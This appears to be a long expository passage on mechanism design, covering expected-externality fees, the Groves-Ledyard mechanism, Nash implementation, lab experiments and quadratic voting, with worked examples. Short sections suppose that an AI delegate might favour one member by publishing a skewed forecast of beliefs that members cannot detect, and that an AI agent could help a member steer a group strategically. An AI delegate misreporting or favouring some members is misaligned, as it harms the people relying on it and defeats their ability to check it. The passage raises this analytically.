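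### Charging for the average harm

Refunding the Clarke tax gives members a reason to lie because each member's tax depends on the others' reports. The economist Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, published a solution in 1979. They charge each member for the average harm that a report like theirs would do, instead of the actual harm. Each fee then depends only on the report of the member who pays it, so the delegate can pass it to the others without giving them a reason to lie.

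Suppose Ana and Chloe have to accept or reject a deal. Each one's value for the deal is equally likely to be anything from −$100 to +$100, regardless of the other's, and both know this. In hundreds of dollars, the values run from −1 to +1. The delegate accepts the deal if their reported values add up to more than zero.

If Chloe is honest and Ana reports a positive value a, Ana's report changes the decision, compared with a report of 0, only when Chloe's value is between −a and 0. This happens with probability a/2, and Chloe then loses a/2 on average. The average harm over all of Chloe's possible values is therefore a²/4, and the same formula holds for negative reports. Each pays the other a quarter of the square of her own report, so the budget balances.

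To see that honesty is best, let Ana's true value be v. The deal goes ahead with probability (1 + a)/2, so her expected payoff is

v(1 + a)/2 − a²/4,

plus whatever Chloe pays her, which she cannot affect. Raising a slightly changes this payoff at the rate (v − a)/2, which is zero when a = v. The table shows the same thing in dollars for Chloe when the deal would cost her $40:

| Chloe reports | Chance of the deal | Average loss from the deal | Fee | Average total cost |
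|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| −20 | 40% | $16 | $1 | $17 |
| **−40** | **30%** | **$12** | **$4** | **$16** |
| −60 | 20% | $8 | $9 | $17 |
| −100 | 0% | $0 | $25 | $25 |

Honesty is best for Chloe only on average. If she found out that Ana's value was +50, an honest report would cost her $44, while a report of −51 would block the deal for a fee of about $6.50.

In this example, each fee equals the average Clarke tax for the same report, but the money goes to the other member. The earlier pair with values between −$3 and +$3 would therefore keep the full average gain of $1 from efficient decisions, compared with $0.50 under the Clarke tax.

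Tideman and Plassmann extend the method to larger groups. The fee for a report of x should rise at the rate x·f(−x), where f(−x) measures how likely the others' total is to be near −x, the point where x just tips the decision. The delegate divides each fee equally among the other members.

If the delegate expects all three members' values to lie anywhere between −$100 and +$100, the fees in the woodland deal are about $2.03 for Ana, $0.93 for Ben and $3.47 for Chloe. The group accepts the deal and keeps the whole $10 gain, whereas the Clarke tax left it $20 worse off. But Chloe now ends up $42 behind, about $2 of which is because she pays more in fees than she receives.

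She would refuse to take part if she could. Hellwig notes that the mechanism can offer every member an expected gain before they learn their own values, but not afterwards. A group could therefore adopt it in advance as a standing rule for many decisions. If members can still withdraw after seeing a particular deal, the budget no longer balances.

### When beliefs do not match

Tideman and Plassmann regard the need for shared beliefs as the mechanism's main weakness. Suppose the delegate charges the fees in the table, but Chloe thinks Ana's value is between −$50 and +$50. Chloe then expects each dollar she adds to her report to be twice as likely to change the decision as the delegate assumed, but the fee is the same. If the deal would cost her $20, she does best to report a loss of $40. If she instead thinks Ana's value is between −$200 and +$200, she does best to report a loss of only $10.

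These errors do no harm if everyone multiplies their true value by the same positive number, because the total still has the right sign. Quadratic voting, the subject of the next section, relies on this. But members with different beliefs may multiply by different numbers, which can lead to the wrong decision. If Ana would gain $30 but reports half that, and Chloe would lose $20 but reports double that, the delegate adds +15 to −40 and rejects a deal that would have made the pair $10 better off.

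### Could an AI delegate supply the beliefs?

Hellwig calls it highly implausible that a mechanism's designer would know what members believe about each other's preferences. An AI delegate might do better than most designers if it had seen the group's past decisions and discussions. But the fees have to match what members themselves believe, so even an accurate forecast of their preferences would work only if the delegate published it and members trusted it more than their own guesses.

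They would also have to trust the delegate not to favour anyone. Suppose it announces that Ana's value is between −$50 and +$50, which doubles the fee for any report Chloe makes. If Chloe knows the true range is twice as wide, she will report a loss of $20 when her real loss is $40. If Ana would gain $30, the pair then accepts a deal that leaves them $10 worse off in total. Members could catch this only by checking the forecast, because the delegate has applied the rules correctly to the reports it received.

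Learning the forecast from past reports also lets members manipulate it. Ana's fee depends on what the delegate expects of Chloe, and Chloe receives the money. By reporting small values for a while, Chloe could convince the delegate that she rarely has more than $50 at stake, which would double what Ana pays for any given report. The forecast should therefore be based on evidence that members cannot easily influence.

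I think a delegate could supply good enough beliefs for some groups, particularly those that make many similar decisions. But better prediction also weakens the mechanism. If Chloe has an AI adviser that can predict Ana's report, she can again save $40 by paying $6.50. The delegate cannot avoid this problem by choosing fees that work for every possible belief, because, as Hellwig points out, requiring honesty to be best under every belief is the same as requiring strategy-proofness.

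### The Groves-Ledyard mechanism

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a mechanism in 1977 that does not depend on beliefs. It is for choosing an amount, such as the size of a park or an exchange rate, rather than for a yes-or-no decision. Groves and Ledyard (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, set out its rules:

- Each member i sends a number mᵢ, which may be negative. It is the amount that i wants to add to what the others have requested.
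- The group's decision, y, is the sum of these messages.
- Each member pays a fixed share of the cost, plus a penalty for differing from the others, minus an amount that depends on how much the others differ among themselves.

With equal cost shares in a group of n, member i's tax is

Cᵢ = qy/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n)(mᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ² ].

Here q is the cost of each unit, μᵢ is the average of the others' messages, and σᵢ² is the sum of their squared distances from that average, divided by n − 2. The delegate chooses the penalty parameter γ, which must be positive.

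The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* show why the result is efficient when utility is quasilinear. Member i takes the others' messages as given and raises mᵢ until one more unit is worth exactly what it adds to the tax:

vᵢ′(y) = q/n + γ(mᵢ − y/n).

Adding this up over all members gives

Σ vᵢ′(y) = q,

because the messages sum to y and the penalty terms cancel. One more unit is therefore worth exactly its cost to the group as a whole, which is the condition for an efficient amount.

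Take the group whose members prefer exchange rates of 2, 4 and 9 and lose half the squared distance in dollars. A rate costs nothing to provide, so q is 0. With a penalty parameter of 1, the equilibrium is:

| | Preferred rate | Message | Loss at the group's rate of 5 | Tax | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1.33 | $4.50 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Ben | 4 | 0.67 | $0.50 | −$11.50 | −$11.00 |
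| Chloe | 9 | 5.67 | $8.00 | $11.00 | $19.00 |

The rate is efficient and the taxes add up to zero, but none of the messages is a truthful rate. Ana sends a negative number even though she wants a rate of 2, because the others have asked for more than that.

The mechanism also takes into account how much members care, although they don't report this directly. If Chloe's losses were ten times as large, the equilibrium messages would be −3.33, −1.33 and 12.67, and the group's rate would be 8, which is the efficient rate for those losses. The budget would still balance.

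With three members and no cost to share, Ana's tax simplifies to

(γ/6) × [ (m_A − m_B)² + (m_A − m_C)² − 2(m_B − m_C)² ].

Each pair's squared difference adds the same amount to the tax of each member of the pair and takes twice that amount off the third member's tax. The budget therefore balances for any messages the members send, including those far from equilibrium. As with Groves and Loeb's rebates, the group needs at least three members.

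Groves and Ledyard do not assume quasilinear utility, so their efficiency result also covers members who value money more when they have less of it. But the tax can hurt people with unusual preferences. In one of their examples, one member does not care about a public good on which everyone else would spend all they have. That member owes a share of the cost plus a penalty for sending a different message from the others, and the total is more than the member owns. To prove that an equilibrium exists, Groves and Ledyard have to assume that efficient decisions always leave some private goods over. Even then, a member can end up worse off than by staying out.

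### What Nash equilibrium makes possible

The messages in the table form a **Nash equilibrium**, meaning that each is a best reply to the messages the others actually send. A mechanism implements a decision rule in Nash equilibrium if, whatever the members' preferences, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium gives an outcome the rule allows.

Eric Maskin worked out in 1977 which rules a group can implement in this way. *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) explains that the rule must be monotonic, as in the earlier proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. This means that an outcome it selects must stay selected unless that outcome falls below another in someone's ranking. In a group of three or more, monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also allows any outcome that all members but one rank first.

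Payments let such a rule respond to how much people care, because they give Chloe more outcomes to rank. If her loss from the deal rises from $40 to $60, she starts to prefer "reject the deal and pay $50" to "accept the deal and pay nothing".

Requiring only Nash equilibrium instead of strategy-proofness lets a group do more only in some settings. Laffont and Maskin note that if members may have any preferences and the rule always picks a single outcome, a rule that works in Nash equilibrium also works in dominant strategies, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies. With quasilinear utility, they find that the two standards allow the same decisions about public goods for the rules they study, but different payments, which gives the group the freedom it needs to balance its budget.

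It also explains why members cannot simply report their values. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that if members report their values, and honesty is a Nash equilibrium whatever those values are, the mechanism is strategy-proof. Any report Ben might send would be honest for some possible values, so if Chloe should be honest whenever Ben is, she should be honest whatever he reports. The Groves-Ledyard mechanism avoids strategy-proofness, and the budget problem that comes with it, by having members send messages whose best size depends on what the others send.

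### Finding the equilibrium

Chloe cannot work out her equilibrium message from her own preferences. The group could instead hold several rounds, with each member replying to the previous round's messages. Whether this works depends on the penalty. If everyone starts by sending their preferred rate and then always sends the best reply to the last round, the group's rate changes as follows:

| Penalty parameter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
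|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | −7.5 | 20.6 | −14.5 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 15 | −3 | 11.4 | −0.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 15 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 13.3 |

With a low penalty, members overreact to each other. If the others' total is too high, all three cut their messages at once and the rate ends up too low. In this example, the swings grow without limit if the penalty is below 0.75. With a very high penalty, members are so reluctant to differ from each other that the rate hardly moves.

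A penalty of 3 works immediately because each member's best message is then a third of their preferred rate, whatever the others send. The payments are the same as under Groves and Loeb's balanced rebates. But, as with those rebates, the delegate has to know in advance how steeply members' losses rise.

The exchange-rate example has only one equilibrium, but without quasilinear utility there can be several. The *Mechanism Design* notes point out that members might then misrepresent their preferences to steer the group towards the equilibrium they like best.

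### Laboratory results

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested penalty parameters of 1 and 100 on 20 students at the California Institute of Technology. Groups of five chose how much of a public good to provide, for 25 paid rounds at each value. The efficient amount was 5 units, although one member of each group disliked the good and preferred none.

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 100 |
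|---|---|---|
| Share of possible group earnings | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Messages that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the last round | 40% | 80% |

Group earnings were high even with the low penalty because the taxes only move money between members, so those earnings are little evidence that individuals had found their best messages. Many mistakes cost almost nothing under the low penalty. For example, the member who disliked the good often earned the same, after rounding, from a message of −2 as from the equilibrium message of −1.

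The result for the high penalty is encouraging, but the task may have been unusually easy. In that equilibrium all five members sent the same message, 1, so participants could reach it by copying each other. Participants also sent whole numbers, and under Chen and Plott's payoffs the best reply to four messages of 0 is another 0, in which case the group provides nothing. Groups did not get stuck there, but a group that started further from the efficient amount might have.

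Later experiments looked at how people learn. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy 2005), an early version of the five-mechanism comparison mentioned above, found that people roughly choose the best reply to the average of others' messages over the last few rounds. This behavior always leads to equilibrium if there is only one equilibrium and each member's best message rises when the others' messages rise. The exchange-rate example meets that second condition when the penalty is at least 3. In Healy's experiment, play under the Groves-Ledyard mechanism came close to equilibrium.

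A mechanism that Mark Walker proposed in 1981 did much worse. In theory it is better than Groves and Ledyard's, because its equilibrium is also efficient and balanced but leaves nobody worse off than they started. Healy found that behavior did not settle down, and participants often ended up with less than their initial endowment. An earlier comparison by Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang, which Healy summarizes, also found Walker's mechanism unstable and significantly less efficient than Groves and Ledyard's.

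Designers can plan for this. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) compared three mechanisms and found that Chen's came closest to its equilibrium and approached it fastest. Chen designed the mechanism so that each person's best message rises when other people's messages rise.

### Members who look further ahead

AI agents could run hundreds of rounds in seconds, or the delegate could ask for members' preferences and calculate the equilibrium itself. Either would save the members a long search, but it would also give Chloe a new way to gain, by pretending to have different preferences throughout and letting the others adjust to her.

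With a penalty parameter of 1, Chloe does best to act as if she preferred a rate of about 5.6 instead of 9. The group's rate falls to 3.9, but her tax falls so much that her total cost drops from $19 to about $14. With a penalty of 100, the equilibrium taxes are only a few cents, so she does best to act as if she preferred a rate of about 20, almost the same exaggeration as when reports were free. This raises the group's rate to 8.7 and cuts her total cost from about $8 to $1.

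The high penalty that worked well in the laboratory could therefore work badly with more strategic members. Most of Chen and Plott's participants responded to what the others had recently done. Few people would work out how to steer a whole group over many rounds, but an AI agent acting for Chloe might.

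## Quadratic voting with money

Quadratic voting applies the quadratic pricing of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism to yes-or-no decisions. Members buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² dollars. The side with more votes wins, and the delegate shares each member's payment equally among the other members. Unlike the expected-externality mechanism, quadratic voting does not require the delegate to know what members believe about each other, because members decide for themselves how many votes are worth buying.

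### How votes come to reflect intensity

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each believe that every vote they buy raises their chance of getting their way by 20 percentage points. The woodland deal would cost Chloe $40, so each vote against it is worth $8 to her. Successive votes cost $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so she stops at four. Each vote is worth $6 to Ana, who buys three, and $4 to Ben, who buys two. All three buy one vote for every $10 they have at stake.

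| | Value of the deal | Votes | Payment | Refund | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +$30 | +3 | $9 | $10.00 | +$31.00 |
| Ben | +$20 | +2 | $4 | $12.50 | +$28.50 |
| Chloe | −$40 | −4 | $16 | $6.50 | −$49.50 |
| **Total** | **+$10** | **+1** | **$29** | **$29.00** | **+$10.00** |

The votes add up to +1, so the group accepts the deal. The budget balances, and the group keeps the whole $10 gain. As under the expected-externality mechanism, members cannot affect their own refunds, so refunding the money does not change how many votes they buy. But Chloe ends up $49.50 worse off, compared with $40 under the Clarke tax.

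In general, suppose a member has u dollars at stake and each vote adds p to the chance of getting the result she wants. Her expected gain from buying v votes is

puv − v²,

which is largest when v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, the vote total is p/2 times the group's total value. The two totals then have the same sign, so the group makes the efficient decision.

Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made a similar argument in 1980 for choosing amounts of public goods, and the economist Glen Weyl proposed the yes-or-no version in 2012. Goeree and Zhang independently arrived at a related mechanism, and they explain in *One Man, One Bid* why p might be roughly constant. In a large electorate, one person's votes have so little effect on the odds that each extra vote changes them by about as much as the last.

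### Why the price has to be the square

If v votes cost c(v), a member buys votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth to her, so c′(v) = pu. Votes are proportional to values only if c′(v) is proportional to v, which makes c(v) a multiple of v². *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2015) proves that, if members treat p as fixed, no other smooth cost function that rises ever more steeply leads to the efficient decision in every group.

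The woodland deal shows the problem with other prices. The group should accept the deal if Chloe would lose $40 and reject it if she would lose $60.

| Price of v votes | Votes are proportional to | Chloe loses $40 | Chloe loses $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | The square of the value | Reject (wrong) | Reject |
| v² | The value | Accept | Reject |
| v³ | The square root of the value | Accept | Accept (wrong) |

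The cheaper price gives Chloe's intensity too much weight. Ana and Ben's combined votes are proportional to 900 + 400 = 1,300 and hers to 1,600, so she blocks a deal worth having. The steeper price gives intensity too little weight, so two people with moderate gains outvote one with a larger loss.

As the price approaches a fixed amount per vote, the person with the most at stake decides alone. If the price instead rises very steeply with each additional vote, everyone buys nearly the same number of votes, and the result is majority rule.

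### Do members see the same chance?

The derivation depends on p being the same for everyone. It is exactly the same in the earlier example where Ana's and Chloe's values are each equally likely to be anything from −$100 to +$100. In equilibrium, each buys one vote for every $20 at stake. The other person's votes are then equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and +5, so every vote has a 10% chance of tipping the decision. If the deal would cost Chloe $40, she buys two votes for $4, which is also her fee under the expected-externality mechanism.

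This pattern no longer holds when a third member with the same range of values joins. The combined votes of the other two are more likely to be close to zero than far from it, so Chloe's first vote has a better chance of tipping the decision than her fourth. As a result, members who care a lot buy fewer votes per dollar at stake than members who care a little.

Quadratic voting is also not strategy-proof. If Chloe knew that Ana and Ben would buy five votes in total, she would buy slightly more than five. That would cost her about $25 and save her $40, but the group would lose a deal worth $10. If Ana knew that the others' votes added up to −2, she would buy just over two votes instead of three. A voter's best number of votes always depends on what the others do, so quadratic voting can at best work in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

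Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, worked out that equilibrium for a large group. In their model, members' values are independent draws from a distribution that all members know, with a highest and a lowest possible value. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that a very close vote produces an outcome between acceptance and rejection, as a disputed recount might. The equilibrium depends on whether the average of the distribution is zero.

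**If the average is zero**, either side could win, and members buy votes almost in proportion to their values, though the number they buy falls slowly as the group grows. Suppose everyone buys β votes per dollar at stake. In a group of N people, the total typically varies over a range proportional to β√N, so the chance that one vote tips the decision is proportional to 1/(β√N). Since β is proportional to that chance, β² is proportional to 1/√N, and β to 1 over the fourth root of N.

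For example, if members' values are equally likely to be anything from −$50 to +$50, a member with $40 at stake buys about one vote for $1.11 in a group of 100. In a group of 10,000, the same member buys a third of a vote for 11 cents.

The votes are still not exactly proportional to values, and the differences could bias the result towards one side. Lalley and Weyl prove that as the group grows, this bias becomes negligible compared with the random variation in the vote total. Their measure of harm, expected inefficiency, also approaches zero. It is 0% if the group always chooses the better option, 50% if it tosses a coin, and 100% if it always chooses the worse one.

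If members' average value is not zero, assuming that everyone sees the same chance of changing the outcome leads to a contradiction. Suppose members gain $10 on average from a deal. If a large group bought votes strictly in proportion to their values, the deal would win so reliably that nobody's vote would matter. Members would then stop buying votes, and a single opponent could defeat the deal for a few cents.

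The equilibrium avoids this because it includes a rare kind of member, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist. Suppose nobody can lose more than $50 from the result. Someone who would lose $50 would pay up to that amount to overturn it, which buys about 7.1 votes. If the rest of the group's votes added up to only 5, anyone losing more than $25 would want to overturn the result, and a large group contains many such people. If the votes added up to 10, overturning the result would cost $100 and nobody would try. But then ordinary members would have no reason to buy votes, so the total would not stay at 10.

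The total therefore settles near 7.1, whatever the size of the group. Only a member whose loss is extremely close to $50 finds it worthwhile to buy enough votes to win alone. The chance that the group contains such a member is roughly proportional to 1/N. If there is one, she usually wins, and the group makes the wrong decision.

This small risk is why everyone else votes at all. In a group of 1,000, a member who would gain $10 buys about 0.007 votes, for much less than a cent. The extremist faces very different odds from the other members, so the original argument for quadratic voting is false as stated. The argument fails only for a type of member who becomes rarer as the group grows, so the mechanism still works in the limit.

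### How much of this is proved

Lalley and Weyl prove that an equilibrium exists and that expected inefficiency approaches zero in every equilibrium where members with the same value buy the same number of votes. The extremist appears in their results when only very close votes give an in-between outcome. They conjecture that there is essentially only one equilibrium.

Their 2015 paper proves that expected inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/N when the average is not zero, and conjectures the same rate when it is zero. It also conjectures that the results hold when a single vote can switch the outcome completely, as in most real votes.

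Lalley and Weyl report calculations based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the average value is zero. Expected inefficiency is about 4.5% in a community of 101 people and 0.0045% in a city of 100,001. The formulas behind these figures are of little use for groups smaller than about 50, but Weyl also computed equilibria directly for small groups, using a variety of distributions, and none had an expected inefficiency above 4%.

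Estimated inefficiency is higher when there is no limit on how much a member can have at stake. If the distribution of values has a long tail like that of US incomes and a nonzero average, expected inefficiency falls only in proportion to 1/√N and can still be several percent in a group of many thousands. This is a drawback because groups with such uneven stakes have the most to gain from measuring intensity.

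Real voters do not seem to follow the equilibrium closely. Lalley and Weyl cite a laboratory experiment by Goeree and Zhang and a field experiment by Cárdenas and colleagues in which people bought more votes than they would in equilibrium. But on average the number they bought was proportional to their values, so the decisions were still highly efficient. In Goeree and Zhang's experiment, 73% of groups given the option chose quadratic voting over majority voting.

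Errors in judging the odds need not be disastrous either. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, considers members who misjudge their chance of tipping the decision, where the errors have nothing to do with their values. If the average value is zero, he estimates that expected inefficiency in a large group approaches

½ − 1/(2√(1 + s²)),

where s measures how widely members' estimates vary relative to their average. If s is 0.5, this is about 5%. Majority voting has an expected inefficiency of about 10% when values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the average value is not zero, overestimating the odds can even help, because ordinary members buy more votes and deter extremists.

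### Choosing among several options

With three or more options, members who can buy votes for options but not against them tend to put all their spending into votes for one of the two front-runners, because votes for anything else seem wasted. Any two options can become the front-runners because everyone expects them to, and the best option may not be among them.

Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, avoid this by letting members buy votes against options as well as for them. In their quadratic-transfers mechanism, a member who buys a votes for or against an option pays c·a², where c is a fixed price, and does this separately for each option. The delegate divides each member's payment equally among the others. It then picks the winner by lottery. If the options' vote totals are V₁, V₂ and so on, option k wins with probability

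exp(Vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

Totals of 1, 0 and −1 give the three options chances of winning of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Totals of 10, 0 and −10 make the first option almost certain to win.

The lottery solves the problem of the extremist. Because extra support always improves an option's chances, members keep buying votes, and the winning margin grows without limit as the group grows. In Lalley and Weyl's model, by contrast, the margin stays near a fixed number that one person can afford to match. The drawback of the lottery is that a poor option can win by luck, especially when the totals are close.

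Eguia and colleagues prove that, as the group grows, the mechanism's chance of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches 100% and each member's payment approaches zero. This holds in every equilibrium that treats members alike. They assume that members' values are drawn independently from a distribution all members know, that no two options have the same average value, and that the distribution meets a mild technical condition.

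To see why, rank three options as best, middle and worst by average value. If the worst option loses, the group gets one of the two better ones, so members buy more votes against it than for it. By the same reasoning, they buy more votes for the best option than against it. In a large group, the worst option has a negligible chance of winning compared with the best. A vote on the middle option then matters almost only when it decides between the middle and best options, so the group as a whole votes against the middle option too.

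Their numerical example has 300 members. Each is about equally likely to value the three options at 3, 2 and 0 or at 0, 2 and 3. The second option is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest total value unless one type outnumbers the other by at least two to one. The mechanism chooses it more than 96% of the time. It never wins if everyone votes for their favourite or under a random dictator.

The mechanism can still work when members hold some mistaken beliefs. In the same example, if all 300 members wrongly believe that nearly everyone is of the first type, the compromise still wins more than 57% of the time. Mistakes are more dangerous when they are correlated with preferences. If the people who favour a worse option also overestimate their influence, they buy too many votes and their option may win.

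Eguia and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the theorem. The mechanism may be inefficient in small groups or when members' values are correlated, and coalitions can manipulate it. Payments become tiny in a large group, so nobody runs out of money, but richer members' preferences still count for more, as they do under the Clarke tax. They therefore do not recommend the mechanism for democratic elections, and think their results are more relevant to large groups of firms or shareholders.

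### Uncertainty about the group's average

In the models so far, members know how values are distributed, so in a large group they can usually tell in advance which option is better. Real groups are often less sure. Weyl examines the case where nobody knows the average value and each member treats her own value as a small piece of evidence about it.

When a deal looks likely to be worth having, its supporters see their own gains as further evidence that it will win easily, while its opponents see their losses as evidence that the group is more evenly split. The opponents therefore expect a closer vote, in which each vote is more likely to matter, so they buy more votes per dollar at stake than the supporters do. This "Bayesian underdog effect" favours the side that looked weaker at the start.

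The effect causes mistakes only when the two sides' total stakes are fairly close, which is when a mistake costs the group least. Suppose opponents think a tie is 20% more likely than supporters do. If the supporters would gain $110 in total and the opponents would lose $100, the opponents' losses count as $120 and the group wrongly rejects the deal. If the supporters would gain $130, the group still accepts it.

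In Weyl's examples, the expected inefficiency of quadratic voting is never above 5%, even in very large groups. When the average and the individual values both follow normal distributions, it is at most 2.2%. Majority voting has no inefficiency in that case, because the values are symmetric and the larger side also has more at stake. In an example based on the California referendum, inefficiency is 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority voting.

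I would not put much weight on the exact ceiling. Weyl's analysis depends on a conjecture about how such equilibria behave, and he is about 75% confident in conjectures of this kind. Lalley and Weyl, summarizing the same line of work, give a looser limit of 10%. All these examples assume that members know what the decision is worth to them.

### When some members know more than others

Members are often unsure how a decision would affect them, and some know more than others. Quadratic voting lets members buy more votes when they are more confident, which can help the group combine what its members know. Weyl gives an example in which quadratic voting does this successfully and majority voting does not. In other examples, majority voting succeeds and quadratic voting fails, sometimes badly.

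In *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, Liang (2021) considers a vote on an anti-corruption measure. Suppose local officials may have a chance to steal $100, and the theft would cost taxpayers $200 because it would also ruin a public project. The measure would prevent the theft at no cost. The officials know whether they have this chance, but the taxpayers think the probability is 40%.

When theft is possible, the officials vote as if they had $100 at stake and the taxpayers vote as if they had $80 (40% of $200), so the measure usually fails. When theft is impossible, the officials have no reason to vote against the measure, so it usually passes but does no good. Majority voting would pass it every time, provided taxpayers outnumber officials. The problem persists in a larger population, but better information would solve it, because taxpayers who knew that theft was possible would vote as if they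 had $200 at stake.

In this model, quadratic voting fails whenever the probability of corruption times the harm per dollar stolen is less than one. Here that product is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If taxpayers thought the probability was 60%, they would outvote the officials.

Liang adds a cost to the measure in an example based on road building in rural Indonesia. A village of 2,500 voters, seven of them officials, decides whether to spend another $500 on audits. The officials have a 50% chance of being able to steal $763, which would reduce the value of the road by $1,969. Liang finds three equilibria. In two of them, the village almost always pays for the audit when there is nothing to steal and almost never when there is. In the third, it almost never pays for the audit. In all three, the village would do better by ignoring the vote and always paying.

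He then tested a three-person version online, with one official and two taxpayers in each group. The groups used both voting methods for 20 rounds. Theory predicted an average loss of 7.26 points per round under quadratic voting and 6 under majority voting. The ten groups that finished these rounds lost an average of 6.21 points under quadratic voting and 6.28 under majority voting, and the difference was not statistically significant.

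Quadratic voting did better than predicted because many officials who could steal either bought few votes against an audit or voted for one. When an official could steal, groups held an audit 54% of the time, about twice as often as predicted. But the same three people played together throughout and saw the vote totals after each round, so the officials may have been hoping for favours in return. Officials in a large, anonymous population would have less reason to vote this way. When nine groups later chose a method for another 20 rounds, six chose majority voting.

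*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) finds that, even when everyone wants the same result, quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting, where every vote costs the same. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote costs more than the last, which discourages well-informed members from buying enough votes to convey what they know.

Their two-person case shows how. Suppose Ana and Ben each gain $10 if the group picks the right option. Ana can identify it 90% of the time and Ben 60% of the time. They can buy only whole votes, and a tie leads to the wrong option. If Ben buys one vote and Ana buys none, the group is right 60% of the time. Ana could outvote him by buying two votes, which would raise the group's chance of being right to 90%. That increase is worth $3 to her. She would buy the two votes at $1 each, but under quadratic voting they cost $4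 in total, so she leaves the decision to Ben.

Quadratic voting also has a better equilibrium here, in which Ana buys one vote and Ben buys none, but they may not reach it. The example depends on the rule for ties. If a coin toss settled them, Ana could buy a single vote for $1 and raise the group's chances from 60% to 75%. The increase would be worth $1.50 to her, so she would not leave the decision to Ben under either price.

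Benhaim and colleagues show that an ordinary one-person-one-vote majority can also beat both linear and quadratic vote buying. With three equally well-informed members, neither kind of vote buying does better than one vote each, because a majority of the three is more reliable than any one of them. A group therefore needs to know whether its members disagree about what they want or about what would work. A linear price may help if they disagree about what would work, but if they disagree about what they want, it tends to let whoever has the most at stake decide.

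## Voting budgets instead of money, and how people use them

Quadratic voting with money gives richer members more influence, and people in a close community may not want to pay each other. A group can avoid both problems by giving every member the same number of voice credits, an artificial currency that only buys votes, to spread over many issues. Chloe can still buy extra votes on the woodland, but she then has fewer credits for other issues. The group also has no money to refund or burn. However, it can no longer find out how much more one member has at stake than another.

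### What credits can and cannot measure

Suppose the group votes on two proposals, one to sell the woodland and one to build a road. Each member has 100 credits, and v votes on a proposal cost v² credits. If every vote is equally likely to change a result, a member does best to buy votes in proportion to her stakes. With u₁ dollars at stake in the first proposal and u₂ in the second, she buys

vₖ = 10uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂²)

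votes on proposal k.

| | Stake in the woodland | Stake in the road | Votes on the woodland | Votes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40 | $30 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | $5 | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| Chloe | $400 | $300 | 8 | 6 |

Ana and Chloe each cast 8 votes on the sale, although Chloe has ten times as much at stake. If Ana and Ben favour the sale and Chloe opposes it, the group sells the woodland by 18 votes to 8. Chloe loses $400, and the other two gain $45 between them. If votes were bought with money, Chloe would have bought ten times as many as Ana. Ben has only $5 at stake but casts 10 votes, more than Chloe, because nothing else on the agenda matters to him.

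The ballots show how each member weighs one issue against another. Chloe's 8 votes on the woodland and 6 on the road imply that the woodland matters to her a third more. A delegate that wants to know these trade-offs may get much of what it needs from the ballots, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each member.

One option is to give every member the same number of voting credits. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, relate this equal budget to relative utilitarianism, the view that a group should rescale each person's values to the same range before adding them up. A group may prefer equal budgets on principle, because they stop anyone from gaining influence by claiming to feel everything more deeply. But they give no extra protection to a member who has more to lose.

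### Influence points

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed an early system of this kind for choosing amounts, such as hectares of woodland and numbers of homes. As Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the organiser proposes an amount for each item, and each member asks for changes up or down. The squares of a member's requested changes cannot add up to more than her budget of influence points.

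Suppose the delegate proposes 100 hectares and 50 homes, and everyone has 25 points:

| | Change in woodland | Change in homes | Points spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −3 | +4 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| Ben | 0 | +5 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| Chloe | +4 | −3 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+6** | |

The new proposal is 101 hectares and 56 homes. Members then make new requests, and the process continues until the requests cancel out.

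If influence equalled the number of points spent, Chloe would put all 25 on whichever item mattered most to her. Tideman and Plassmann note that ordinary point voting almost always has this effect. Under the square rule, each further unit of change takes more points than the last, so she divides her points. Her requests are then proportional to what one more unit of each item is worth to her. If one hectare of woodland is worth as much to her as 9 homes, she asks for nine times as large a change in hectares as in homes.

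If the requests cancel out and further changes bring members diminishing gains, no other choice could help one member without hurting another. The result maximises a weighted total of members' values, with weights that offset differences in stakes. If one more unit of everything matters ten times as much to Chloe as to Ana, Chloe's values get a tenth of the weight of Ana's.

Like the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, the system reaches its result over several rounds, so a member who looks ahead may gain by steering the others.

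### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler scheme called storable votes. In the version for referendums, everyone casts one ordinary vote on each proposal and adds a bonus vote to one of them. Casella and Sanchez explain that one bonus vote is enough because, in a large electorate where people's values are independent, anyone with several would do best to put them all on the same proposal.

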